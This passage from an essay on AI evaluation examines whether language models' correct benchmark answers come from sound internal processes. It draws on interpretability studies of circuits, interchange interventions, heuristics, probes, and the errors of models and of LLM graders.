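4. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite $L$ with the saved activations and let the later layers continue as normal.
5. Make the same change in the algorithm. With $s = 9$ and $c = 3$, it predicts 12.

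If the network answers 12, it passes the test. An answer of 6 would suggest that it does not use $L$, and an answer of 15 would suggest that $L$ already holds the sum of all three digits.

One success is weak evidence that $L$ holds $a+b$. A network that stored $b+c$ at $L$ would also answer 12, because $1 + (5 + 6) = 12$. Each digit in the second problem is three larger than the matching digit in the first, so replacing any two digits of the first problem with those of the second adds six to the answer. Saving the activations from (7, 5, 4) instead distinguishes the two hypotheses, because the network should then answer 15 if $L$ holds $a+b$ and 10 if it holds $b+c$.

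Researchers therefore test many pairs of problems. Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's:

$$\text{interchange accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,x')} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{network}_{L \leftarrow x'}(x) = \text{algorithm}_{s \leftarrow x'}(x)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the problem the network is solving, $x'$ is the problem that supplies the saved activations, $N$ is the number of pairs, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Three digits give 1,000 problems and therefore a million ordered pairs. The network that stores $b+c$ would match the $a+b$ algorithm on only 6.7% of these pairs, those where the first and third digits change by the same amount from $x$ to $x'$. That network still gets every sum right, and by a sound method. Low interchange accuracy is evidence against one algorithm at one location, and a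 network that fails the test may still be reasoning soundly in another way.

Two networks with identical answers can also differ in interchange accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gives the right answer on all four possible inputs to a small logic problem. Testing two internal variables on 16 ordered pairs of inputs each takes 32 swaps. The network fails six of them, so its interchange accuracy is 81.25%. Further training on the swaps raised this to 100% without changing the network's ordinary answers, so a benchmark made of those four inputs could not have detected the difference.

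An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when researchers can match each of its variables to a part of the network so that changing either one always has the same effect. Interchange tests don't fully establish this. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that they cover only internal states that real inputs produce. They can also fail to show when a step happens. For example, the network would pass every swap described above even if $L$ held $a$ and $b$ separately and the network added them later.

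A perfect match is unlikely in a network trained on a complex task, according to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), so researchers usually report a percentage. An interchange accuracy of 80% could mean that the algorithm fits loosely on all inputs, or that it fits exactly on most and fails on the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a method for looking for groups of inputs on which every swap succeeds. Validating a benchmark item by item requires this detail, because a single average for the whole network does not show which answers came from the algorithm.

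### Circuits that explain successes but not errors

Researchers usually validate a circuit by replacing the activity of the rest of the network with averages or with activity from other inputs, then checking whether the circuit alone behaves like the full model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* whether circuits that do well on this test also reproduce the model's mistakes.

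Zhang and colleagues' main example was a name-completion task. The model reads a sentence such as "Katie and Vanessa went to the park, and Vanessa gave a bone to" and should continue with the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 small, an early language model that interpretability researchers often study, got 884 of 100,000 such prompts wrong. To test each circuit, they replaced the rest of the network with averages. The circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The best-known circuit, which other researchers assembled by hand from 26 attention heads, reproduced only 15.2% of the errors, even though it scored 0.956 on a standard measure of faithfulness, where 1 means that on average the circuit favors the right name as strongly as the full model does.

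Average agreement is weak evidence of the model's method here because the model is nearly always right. A one-line program that always picks the name that appears once would agree with GPT-2 small on 99.1% of the prompts, including every one the model got right, although it contains nothing taken from the model. Any method that solves the task will match the model's correct answers, but different methods make different mistakes, so the model's errors are better evidence of which method it uses. A teacher can work out that a pupil is striking out shared digits from seeing 12/24 simplified to 1/4, but not from seeing 16/64 simplified to 1/4, because that answer is correct.

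Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-built circuit had left out. They restored attention heads at 63 selected positions and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same size reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors. The restored heads carried information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced that information with what the heads would carry if the object were a snack, the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The object given has no bearing on who receives it, but it affected the model's choice of name. A researcher relying on the original circuit would have missed this and judged the model's method sounder than it was.

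Some of the gap may arise because models tend to make errors when two answers are nearly tied, and any small inaccuracy in the circuit can then change the result. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close to a tie, the gap shrank in several other tasks but remained in every version of name completion. On a task about completing Python documentation, one circuit reproduced slightly more of the errors (69.4%) than of the correct answers (65.6%). Zhang and colleagues recommend matching a model's errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

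### Several explanations for the same evidence

Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values fit the available data equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that explanations of neural networks can have this problem. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 of them did the task perfectly. Each of these had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. The researchers also tried two rival algorithms for the task, and both fitted the network with perfect interchange accuracy.

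Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so the problem may be less severe in language models, which learn many tasks. But Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, also found multiple circuits for the same task in GPT-2. They searched for circuits for the name-completion task while penalising the reuse of connections from earlier circuits. Two of the resulting circuits each solved the task with 100% accuracy but shared only 96 of their combined 2,351 connections (4.1%), close to the overlap expected by chance.

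Interchange tests have another weakness when many neurons jointly represent one variable. The researcher needs a mathematical map from the activations to the variable, and a sufficiently flexible map can perform the computation that the test is meant to find in the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. They reached 100% interchange accuracy on name completion with language models whose weights were random. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps. This precaution is reasonable, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always do so.

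Better experiments can sometimes show which explanation of a network's behavior is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which two neurons, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the input. Ablation therefore cannot show whether the network relies on A, on B or on both. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters. The researcher knew where to intervene in this example, but finding the intervention that distinguishes between explanations in a large network is an unsolved problem.

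An ambiguity matters for judging a benchmark when a sound algorithm and a heuristic both fit the evidence. Whether a network stores $a+b$ or $b+c$ makes no difference, since both methods are sound. A heuristic and a sound algorithm can easily both fit if researchers take their swaps from the benchmark itself. On the teacher's four fractions, striking out digits and dividing by the common factor give the same values, so swaps among those four may fail to separate the two methods. The swaps need to cover the whole range of problems on which the reasoning is supposed to be sound. They also need to cover different wordings, because *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that models use different circuits for differently worded versions of one task.

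### What current methods can do on frontier models

Most of the detailed results above come from small or old models, but researchers also apply some of the same methods to large ones. Yavuz describes a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire on Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. Removing 18 neurons changed the model's answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", but removing 18 random neurons did not. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can trace circuits through ordinary neurons without first training a second network to break the activations into more interpretable units.

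AI companies can also examine their own most capable models. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, reported in April 2026 that representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 causally influence its outputs. One of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with new models, covers large-scale monitoring of internal activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. These methods can find particular representations in a frontier model and show that they affect its outputs. A validation study would have the harder task of judging whether the process behind each of hundreds of benchmark answers was sound. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warns that it may widen as models grow.

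Outside researchers have fewer options because the companies behind most widely used models let them see, at best, the probabilities of possible next words. They can study an open model instead, but Chlenski and colleagues found that attention patterns, which are among the most convenient internal signals, only weakly predicted which parts of the input affected the answer, even though the patterns were very similar across models. Deleting parts of the input and watching the output measures that effect directly and requires no internal access.

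### How errors in measuring T affect a validation study

A study of benchmark scores can compare the surrogate S only with an estimate of the true endpoint T. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four sources of error in such estimates. The first is variation due to the sample of inputs and the settings of the method, which more data reduces. More data does not help with the other three, which arise if no available explanation fits the network well, if several fit equally well, or if the method measures the wrong thing, as when someone uses a probe to show that a network uses certain information. The paper adds that researchers typically report interchange accuracy without a margin of error.

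The simplest consequence is that real differences look smaller than they are. Suppose a model reaches a share $q$ of its answers by a sound process. An instrument recognises a sound process with probability $\mathrm{Se}$ (its sensitivity) and an unsound one with probability $\mathrm{Sp}$ (its specificity). The share of answers it labels sound is

$$m = \mathrm{Se}\,q + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-q).$$

If a new training method changes $q$ from $q_1$ to $q_2$ and the error rates stay the same, the measured change is

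$$m_2 - m_1 = (\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)(q_2-q_1).$$

If an instrument correctly classifies 80% of soundly reasoned answers and 80% of unsoundly reasoned ones, a real increase in sound answers from 50% to 80% appears as an increase from 50% to 68%, which is 18 points instead of 30. A weak association between benchmark scores and measured soundness could therefore mean that the benchmark is a poor surrogate for sound reasoning or that the instrument is inaccurate.

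Measurement errors can also make a benchmark look better than it is if they depend on whether the model's answer is right. The circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested reproduced correct answers far better than incorrect ones, so an instrument based on such circuits might mislabel an unsound process as sound more often when the answer is right. Suppose training teaches a model a shortcut that raises its score but leaves the share of answers produced by sound processes at 50%. The instrument still correctly labels 80% of sound processes, but it now mislabels 40% of unsound ones instead of 20%, because more of them give right answers. The measured share therefore rises from 50% to 60%, and the higher score would appear to reflect better reasoning even though the reasoning had not improved.

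If researchers knew an instrument's error rates, they could correct for them by solving the first equation for $q$:

$$q = \frac{m + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}.$$

A measured share of 68% then yields the true share of 80%. To estimate the error rates, researchers could run the instrument on networks whose method they already know. Chen and colleagues describe existing benchmarks that test circuit-finding methods against a circuit designed in advance. Running the instrument on networks with random weights can show how often it finds an algorithm that is not there. But these test networks are far simpler than a frontier model, so an instrument that is right 80% of the time on them may do much worse on the models whose scores people want to interpret.

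## Mismatches between answers and internal processes

For a benchmark score to stand in for sound reasoning, right answers should usually come from sound processes and wrong answers from unsound ones. The item-level association is the strength of this link across individual answers. The link can fail when a model reaches a right answer by an unsound process, or when it gives a wrong answer despite having the information it needed for the right one. Interpretability researchers have documented both, but most of them studied how a model handles a whole type of problem rather than judging each answer, so we know more about how mismatches arise than about how common they are.

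### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven language models which of two quantities is larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. One sound method is to convert both to the same unit. Another is to compare the numbers and the units separately: 110 is about 92 times 1.2, but a metre is 100 times a centimetre, so 1.2 m is longer. On a logarithmic scale, the second method is a simple sum:

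$$M = \log_{10}\frac{r_1}{r_2} + \log_{10}\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the units, and the first quantity is larger when $M$ is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, $M = 1.96 - 2 = -0.04$. Sasaki and colleagues call $M$ the quantity margin. A margin of 1 means one quantity is ten times the other.

Accuracy depended heavily on the margin between the two quantities. When one was 10 to 100 times the other, essentially all the answers were right. When the ratio was below about 1.6 (a margin of 0.2 or less), accuracy fell to between 75% and 79%, compared with the 50% that guessing would give. A program that converted units would do equally well on both kinds of item.

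To find out what the models did instead, the researchers measured how strongly each model preferred one answer over the other and tried to predict that preference from different sets of variables. They fitted each regression to 20,000 comparisons and tested it on 5,000 new ones. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, the table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in preference that each set explains.

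| What the regression uses | All comparisons | Margin of 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|
| the margin, which fixes the right answer | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| the exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| the same two differences, in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |
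| all the heuristic cues together | 0.886 | 0.687 |

Across all comparisons, the margin predicts the model's preferences fairly well, because a crude method and an exact one usually agree on easy items. Near the boundary, it barely predicts them. Some of that drop is unavoidable because the margin hardly varies in such a narrow range, but two very crude cues explain three quarters of the variation in the same comparisons.

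These cues fail when two quantities in different units are nearly equal. In both 110 cm versus 1.2 m and 130 cm versus 1.2 m, the larger number is on the left and the larger unit is on the right. A rule that uses only those two facts must give the same answer both times, so one answer will be wrong. This happens with any nearly equal quantities in different units, because the one in the smaller unit has the larger number. When the quantities are further apart, the two cues often agree, as with 5 km and 3 cm, or the difference in number or unit is so large that a rough idea of its size is enough to answer correctly.

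If this account is right, the same process produces the model's right answers and its wrong ones. Whether a particular answer is correct then depends on how close the two quantities are, and is not evidence about the method. The model would get full marks on a test with only easy items.

Sasaki and colleagues also ran interchange interventions that took the difference between the numbers from a second comparison and the difference between the units from a third. On matched examples, the model's answer agreed with the prediction 89.1% of the time. Treating the activations as two quantities on a common scale gave 80.8% agreement, and treating them as four separate numbers and units gave 77.7%. Chance agreement was 50%.

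This is weaker evidence for heuristics than it first appears, because the algorithm in the intervention test adds the two exact differences, which is the second sound method described above. The test therefore favours one exact method over another, and only the regressions support the use of crude cues. More flexible regressions narrowed the gap near the boundary, to 0.356 for the margin against 0.736 for the number and unit differences. When the comparisons mixed metric and imperial lengths, the cues for which number and which unit was larger explained nothing near the boundary on their own, although the full set of heuristic cues still reached 0.636. Sasaki and colleagues accept that exact and heuristic computation may coexist in one model.

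### Arithmetic from partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a "bag of heuristics" in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68 and located the circuit that produced the answers. In Llama3-8B, the circuit accounted for 96% of the full model's performance, and about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to keep the answers correct.

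They then plotted how active each neuron was for different pairs of numbers. One neuron, for example, is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of answers in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a simple rule like this. Several such rules together can give the answer, though no single one does. If one rule raises the probability of results from 150 to 180, another of numbers ending in 8, and a third of results from 155 to 165, only 158 fits all three.

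Zhang and colleagues' results suggest caution about the 96% figure, because Nikankin and colleagues used only problems the model had answered correctly. The neurons' activity patterns are better evidence of how the model reached its answers.

Partial rules can still be sound, though. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it must end in 5. Neither is enough alone, but if the estimate is never off by more than four, only one number in the possible range has the right last digit, so the combination is exact. For example, an estimate of 92 leaves the numbers from 88 to 96, and only 95 ends in 5. This differs from the method taught in school, but it is sound over any range where the estimate stays that accurate, because it uses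 relations that make the answer right. To judge a bag of heuristics, a researcher has to know whether the rules together determine the right answer across the whole range, and a list of the rules is not enough to show this.

### A network that learned a general method

Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave one of the clearest positive cases in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. The sum wraps around as it would on a clock with 113 positions, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

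The network learned to treat each number as an angle. It represents $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$, does the same for $b$, and combines them with a standard identity:

$$\cos\big(w(a+b)\big) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by summing $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over a few values of $w$. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113, so the right answer always gets the highest score. In effect, the network turns a clock hand by $a$ and then by $b$, and reads where it points. Removing the values of $w$ that the proposed method uses ruined the network's answers, while removing the others did not. The researchers could check every pair of numbers because there are only 12,769.

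Earlier, the same network had only memorised its training examples. It answered all of those correctly but failed on most other pairs. Its score on the training examples was still perfect after it learned the general method, so that score could not have revealed the change.

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, wrote arithmetic circuits by hand into the weights of two pretrained language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The modified models scored 99.17% and 100% on six-digit problems, compared with 42.2% and 61.7% for the same models after ordinary fine-tuning on 12,800 examples. Language models of a standard design can therefore carry out an exact procedure, even if they often don't learn one in training.

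### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit decades before Isaac Newton explained orbits by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned the force that explains them. They trained one on simulated planets orbiting a sun, and it predicted positions accurately even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

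Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues gave the trained model a small set of examples with the correct forces, but it predicted the remaining forces poorly. The formula they found to match its predictions bore no resemblance to Newton's and changed depending on which part of the data they used.

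They built a more general test on the same idea, which is that a model's guesses from a few examples reveal which cases it treats as alike. In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers give every position a random label, 0 or 1, train the model on a few labelled sequences, and look at its predictions $\hat y$ for the others. Two quantities summarise the result over many random labellings:

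$$R = P\big(\hat y(x)=\hat y(x') \mid \text{same position}\big), \qquad D = 1 - P\big(\hat y(x)=\hat y(x') \mid \text{different positions}\big).$$

A model that tracks the board should score well on both $R$ and $D$. One that always predicts 0 gets a perfect $R$ but a $D$ of zero. The Othello models tended to group positions by their legal next moves, and so to confuse different boards that allowed the same moves. This is understandable, since their training task only required them to know which moves were legal next.

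These tests show what a model learns easily from new examples, but not directly which computation produced its orbit predictions. A model that used Kepler's geometry would be reasoning soundly about where planets go, but its accuracy on orbits would not be evidence that it had learned mechanics. Because the formula changed with the data, Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model they tested relies on piecemeal heuristics even within physics.

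### Right answers that depend on irrelevant details

During the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays, with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that such networks relied on features unrelated to the disease, such as text markers on the images, and did much worse on images from new hospitals.

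*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu et al., 2025) found that leading models often still chose the right answer to medical questions after the accompanying image was removed. A similar effect can occur with text-only questions. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como et al., 2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models beat physicians on multiple-choice questions about fictional medicine by exploiting shallow cues. Medical knowledge cannot explain the models' score, because the medicine was made up.

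Irrelevant details can also influence a model without changing its answer. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote families of four physics problems that differ in one irrelevant detail, and used algebra software to prove that the correct answer stays the same. One family asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 J each time, but the probability it gave to that answer was 2.8 times as high with the smallest floor as with the largest.

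Mishra and colleagues counted a family as sensitive if the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Half of the 140 families were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 23% were for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Only 25 families were sensitive for both models. The biggest drops came when an irrelevant number nearly matched the answer. In a torque problem whose answer was 6.928 N·m, mentioning a separate system with a torque of 6.9 N·m cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of more than 20,000.

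In 20 strongly affected families, disabling four attention heads in Qwen removed the drop and, on average, reversed it. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, and accuracy on other problems stayed about the same. So the irrelevant number affects the answer through an identifiable route.

Calling the kinetic energy answer unsound would be harsh, because the model may well have computed $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, with the floor area slightly affecting the result. Soundness seems to come in degrees here, so labeling each answer sound or unsound requires deciding how much influence from irrelevant details to tolerate.

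### Wrong answers despite good internal information

A low score can mislead as badly as a high one. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, 1,200 sets of premises with a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions followed, and a single change had made the other half wrong. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%.

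Before it answers, a language model computes a number for each possible next word. The margin is the number for YES minus the number for NO. The model answers YES if the margin is above zero, and here it was above zero on all 1,200 items, by 4.6 standard deviations on average. The margins still helped distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones, because a randomly chosen valid conclusion had a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one 88.7% of the time (a measure known as the AUC). When Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold from zero to about 2.9, accuracy rose to 81.0%. They chose the threshold using 29 of the test's 30 logical structures and checked it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure.

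That improvement is about what the ranking allows. If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.887 puts their centres $d$ standard deviations apart, and the best threshold lies halfway between them:

$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.887) \approx 1.71, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi(d/2) \approx 0.80,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The misplaced threshold therefore accounts for the whole difference between 50% and roughly 80%. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect (81.4%), mainly because it moved the margins back to around zero.

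A model can hold useful information internally without reasoning soundly. A probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.962, but it still reached 0.817 without the premises, so much of what it detected was whether the conclusion sounded plausible. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped. In those cases, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

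The same model also answered YES to every item in a second test, which asked where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. On the longer routes, the AUC was only 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for a probe, barely better than chance. The model scored 50% on both tests, even though its internal processes contained useful information about the correct answers in the first test and almost none in the second.

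Information inside a model can be harder to use than this. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct assess 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which described a hazard. The model flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), while a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. They tried to correct the 79 misses by changing the activations as the model ran. Their best method recovered 19 of them but made the model miss 4 hazards it had previously caught. Another method, which adjusted 20 internal features associated with hazards, had no effect.

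Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. This estimate is probably too large, because they subtract the share of hazards caught from an AUC, which measures something different. They also used a keyword search of the responses to identify which hazards the model caught, and they report that a better search raises the share from 45% to 73%.

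The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of each case would reach an AUC of about 0.83. The failure to correct the misses is still informative, because the researchers scored the model the same way before and after each change.

The format of a question can also make a model fail at something it can do, even when the model is much more capable. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) described an asthma emergency to five leading models and asked how urgently the patient needed care. When the models had to reply with one of four letters, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they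 could answer in their own words, each of the three recommended it in all 25 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly in every run in both formats.

But free text does not always bring out what a model can do. Across 60 cases, six models scored 78.7% when they answered patient-style messages in free text, slightly below their 81.8% on the original exam format. They scored highest, at 84.4%, when they had to answer the same messages with a letter. Part of the difference comes from marking, because many free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient should check first, which a four-point scale cannot record.

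*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* examined the effect inside three smaller open models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that probes could distinguish emergencies from other cases while the model processed the description, with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. Just before the model chose a letter, the signal was weaker, and the features they had identified as medical were inactive. The format therefore seems to interfere more with how the model chooses an answer than with how it represents the case. The direction of the effect also varied among these models, with free text raising accuracy by 17 points in Gemma 3 4B and lowering it by 10 in Gemma 3 12B.

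### Small models, old models and current ones

Almost all the evidence about models' internal processes comes from small or old models. The network that learned clock arithmetic has a single layer, and Vafa and colleagues trained their orbit model specially for their study. Nikankin and colleagues' largest model, Llama3-70B, dates from 2024, as does Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sasaki and colleagues used more recent models, but with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest model Villuri and colleagues used had 8 billion. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models in the triage results were leading systems in early 2026, though newer versions have since replaced them, and those results are based only on the models' answers.

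Some of these faults shrink as models grow. The misplaced threshold that made Qwen3-0.6B answer YES to everything was gone in the 4-billion-parameter version, which scored 93.2% on the same test. The 8-billion-parameter version scored only 84.8%, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading its answers directly from the margin gave 94.2%.

Current models also write out their reasoning, which changes the process under study. When Sasaki and colleagues gave length comparisons to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model trained to write out its steps, it often converted the units explicitly and sometimes checked the conversion in both directions. On an easy pair, it also wrote that one length was "way larger". They looked at only a few such outputs, and their methods for short answers do not carry over easily because the relevant information may be spread over many words. It is therefore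 still an open question how often a current frontier model's right answers come from sound processes.

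## Correct answers with faulty written arguments

Anyone who knows the subject can check the steps a frontier model writes down. This is slow and tests the written argument rather than the model's internal computation, but it has produced figures for leading models, which methods that examine that computation have not.

### Right answers in physics

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 79 questions that need several steps of reasoning and have one exact answer, which makes lucky guesses less likely. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every question once, in numbered steps.

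For each of the 237 solutions, the researchers recorded whether the final answer was right and the first step, if any, that contained a false statement. They counted a false statement even if the model later corrected it or never used it, but they did not count a gap in the justification unless the claim itself was false.

| | No false step | At least one false step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 130 | 24 | 154 |
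| **Wrong answer** | 0 | 83 | 83 |

Of the 154 right answers, 24 (about 16%) came with an argument that contained an error. None of the 83 wrong answers came with an error-free argument, as expected, since true steps from a well-posed question should not lead to a false answer. A wrong answer is therefore very strong evidence of a faulty argument. A right answer is weaker evidence of an error-free argument, raising its probability from 55% (130 of 237) to 84%.

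Most of the 24 errors were minor. Eight occurred in a line of thought that the model was only exploring or later repaired, and seven in side remarks that the answer did not need. Another seven were numerical or algebraic mistakes that did not change the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for the answer. One of them was for a question that asked, among other things, whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is a different quantity from frequency, but the answer was still correct because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency.

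The share of right answers with a bad argument is 16% if any false statement counts and about 1% if only those two solutions do. The seven harmless miscalculations are harder to classify. In one, the model put the same wrong factor into two parts of a formula, where it cancelled. That resembles the pupil who strikes out the sixes in 16/64, because the mistake leaves the answer right only because of a feature of this problem. Counting these seven along with the other two gives 9 of 154, or 6%.

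All three figures depend on difficult judgements. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two AI models independently debated all 237. The human and AI labels agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the answer was right, but only 79.3% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. This second disagreement rate is about twice the share of solutions with correct answers but faulty arguments. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and in doing so set the labels of 16 of those 24 solutions. The right answers were also available during labelling, which may have made errors in the solutions that reached them easier to overlook.

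### Graders that know the answer

Having experts read the arguments is expensive, so researchers often use another model as the grader. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether giving the grader the correct answer helps it check the reasoning.

Eight graders averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.637 without the answer and 0.796 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions a grader flags and the share of clean ones it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. But the extra errors the graders caught were in solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the share flagged changed by −8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3), so there is no sign that knowing the answer helped on these.

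A grader can do very well here without reading any physics. If it flags a solution only when the final answer is wrong, it catches 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and passes all 130 clean ones:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{83}{107}+\tfrac{130}{130}\right) = 0.888.$$

This beats the average of the real graders, although it misses every error behind a right answer.

The researchers then gave seven of the graders 82 solutions with wrong answers and presented each solution's own answer as the correct reference. Graders flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had the true reference, and 39 points fewer than when they had no reference. Strong graders were also affected. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions with no reference and 19% with the false one. When the researchers instead paired clean solutions with a false reference answer, this made graders flag 58 points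 more of them. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, graders blamed a step inside the derivation.

This can happen even when nobody plants a false answer. Of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. A grader who knows the right answer therefore tends to make errors that make a benchmark look more valid than it is, so anyone validating one should withhold the reference answer from graders.

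### Why the rates differ so much

Early reasoning models did far worse. In *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri et al., 2025), seven evaluators, all with olympiad medals or doctoral-level training, read models' solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems with a definite final answer, five models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, got between 31% and 63% of the answers right, but only 0% to 14.3% of those answers came with a fully correct solution. The samples were probably small, as 14.3% is one in seven.

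In one of their examples, the task is to find every function that satisfies $f(x^2-y^2) = x f(x) - y f(y)$. A model tries $f(x)=kx$, confirms that it works and gives it as the answer. The answer is correct, but the solution never shows that no other function works, which is the hard part.

It helps to separate two quantities. Let $v$ be the share of attempts with a valid argument, and $g$ the chance that an invalid argument still ends in the right answer. If valid arguments always lead to right answers, then

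$$P(\text{valid} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{v}{v + (1-v)\,g}.$$

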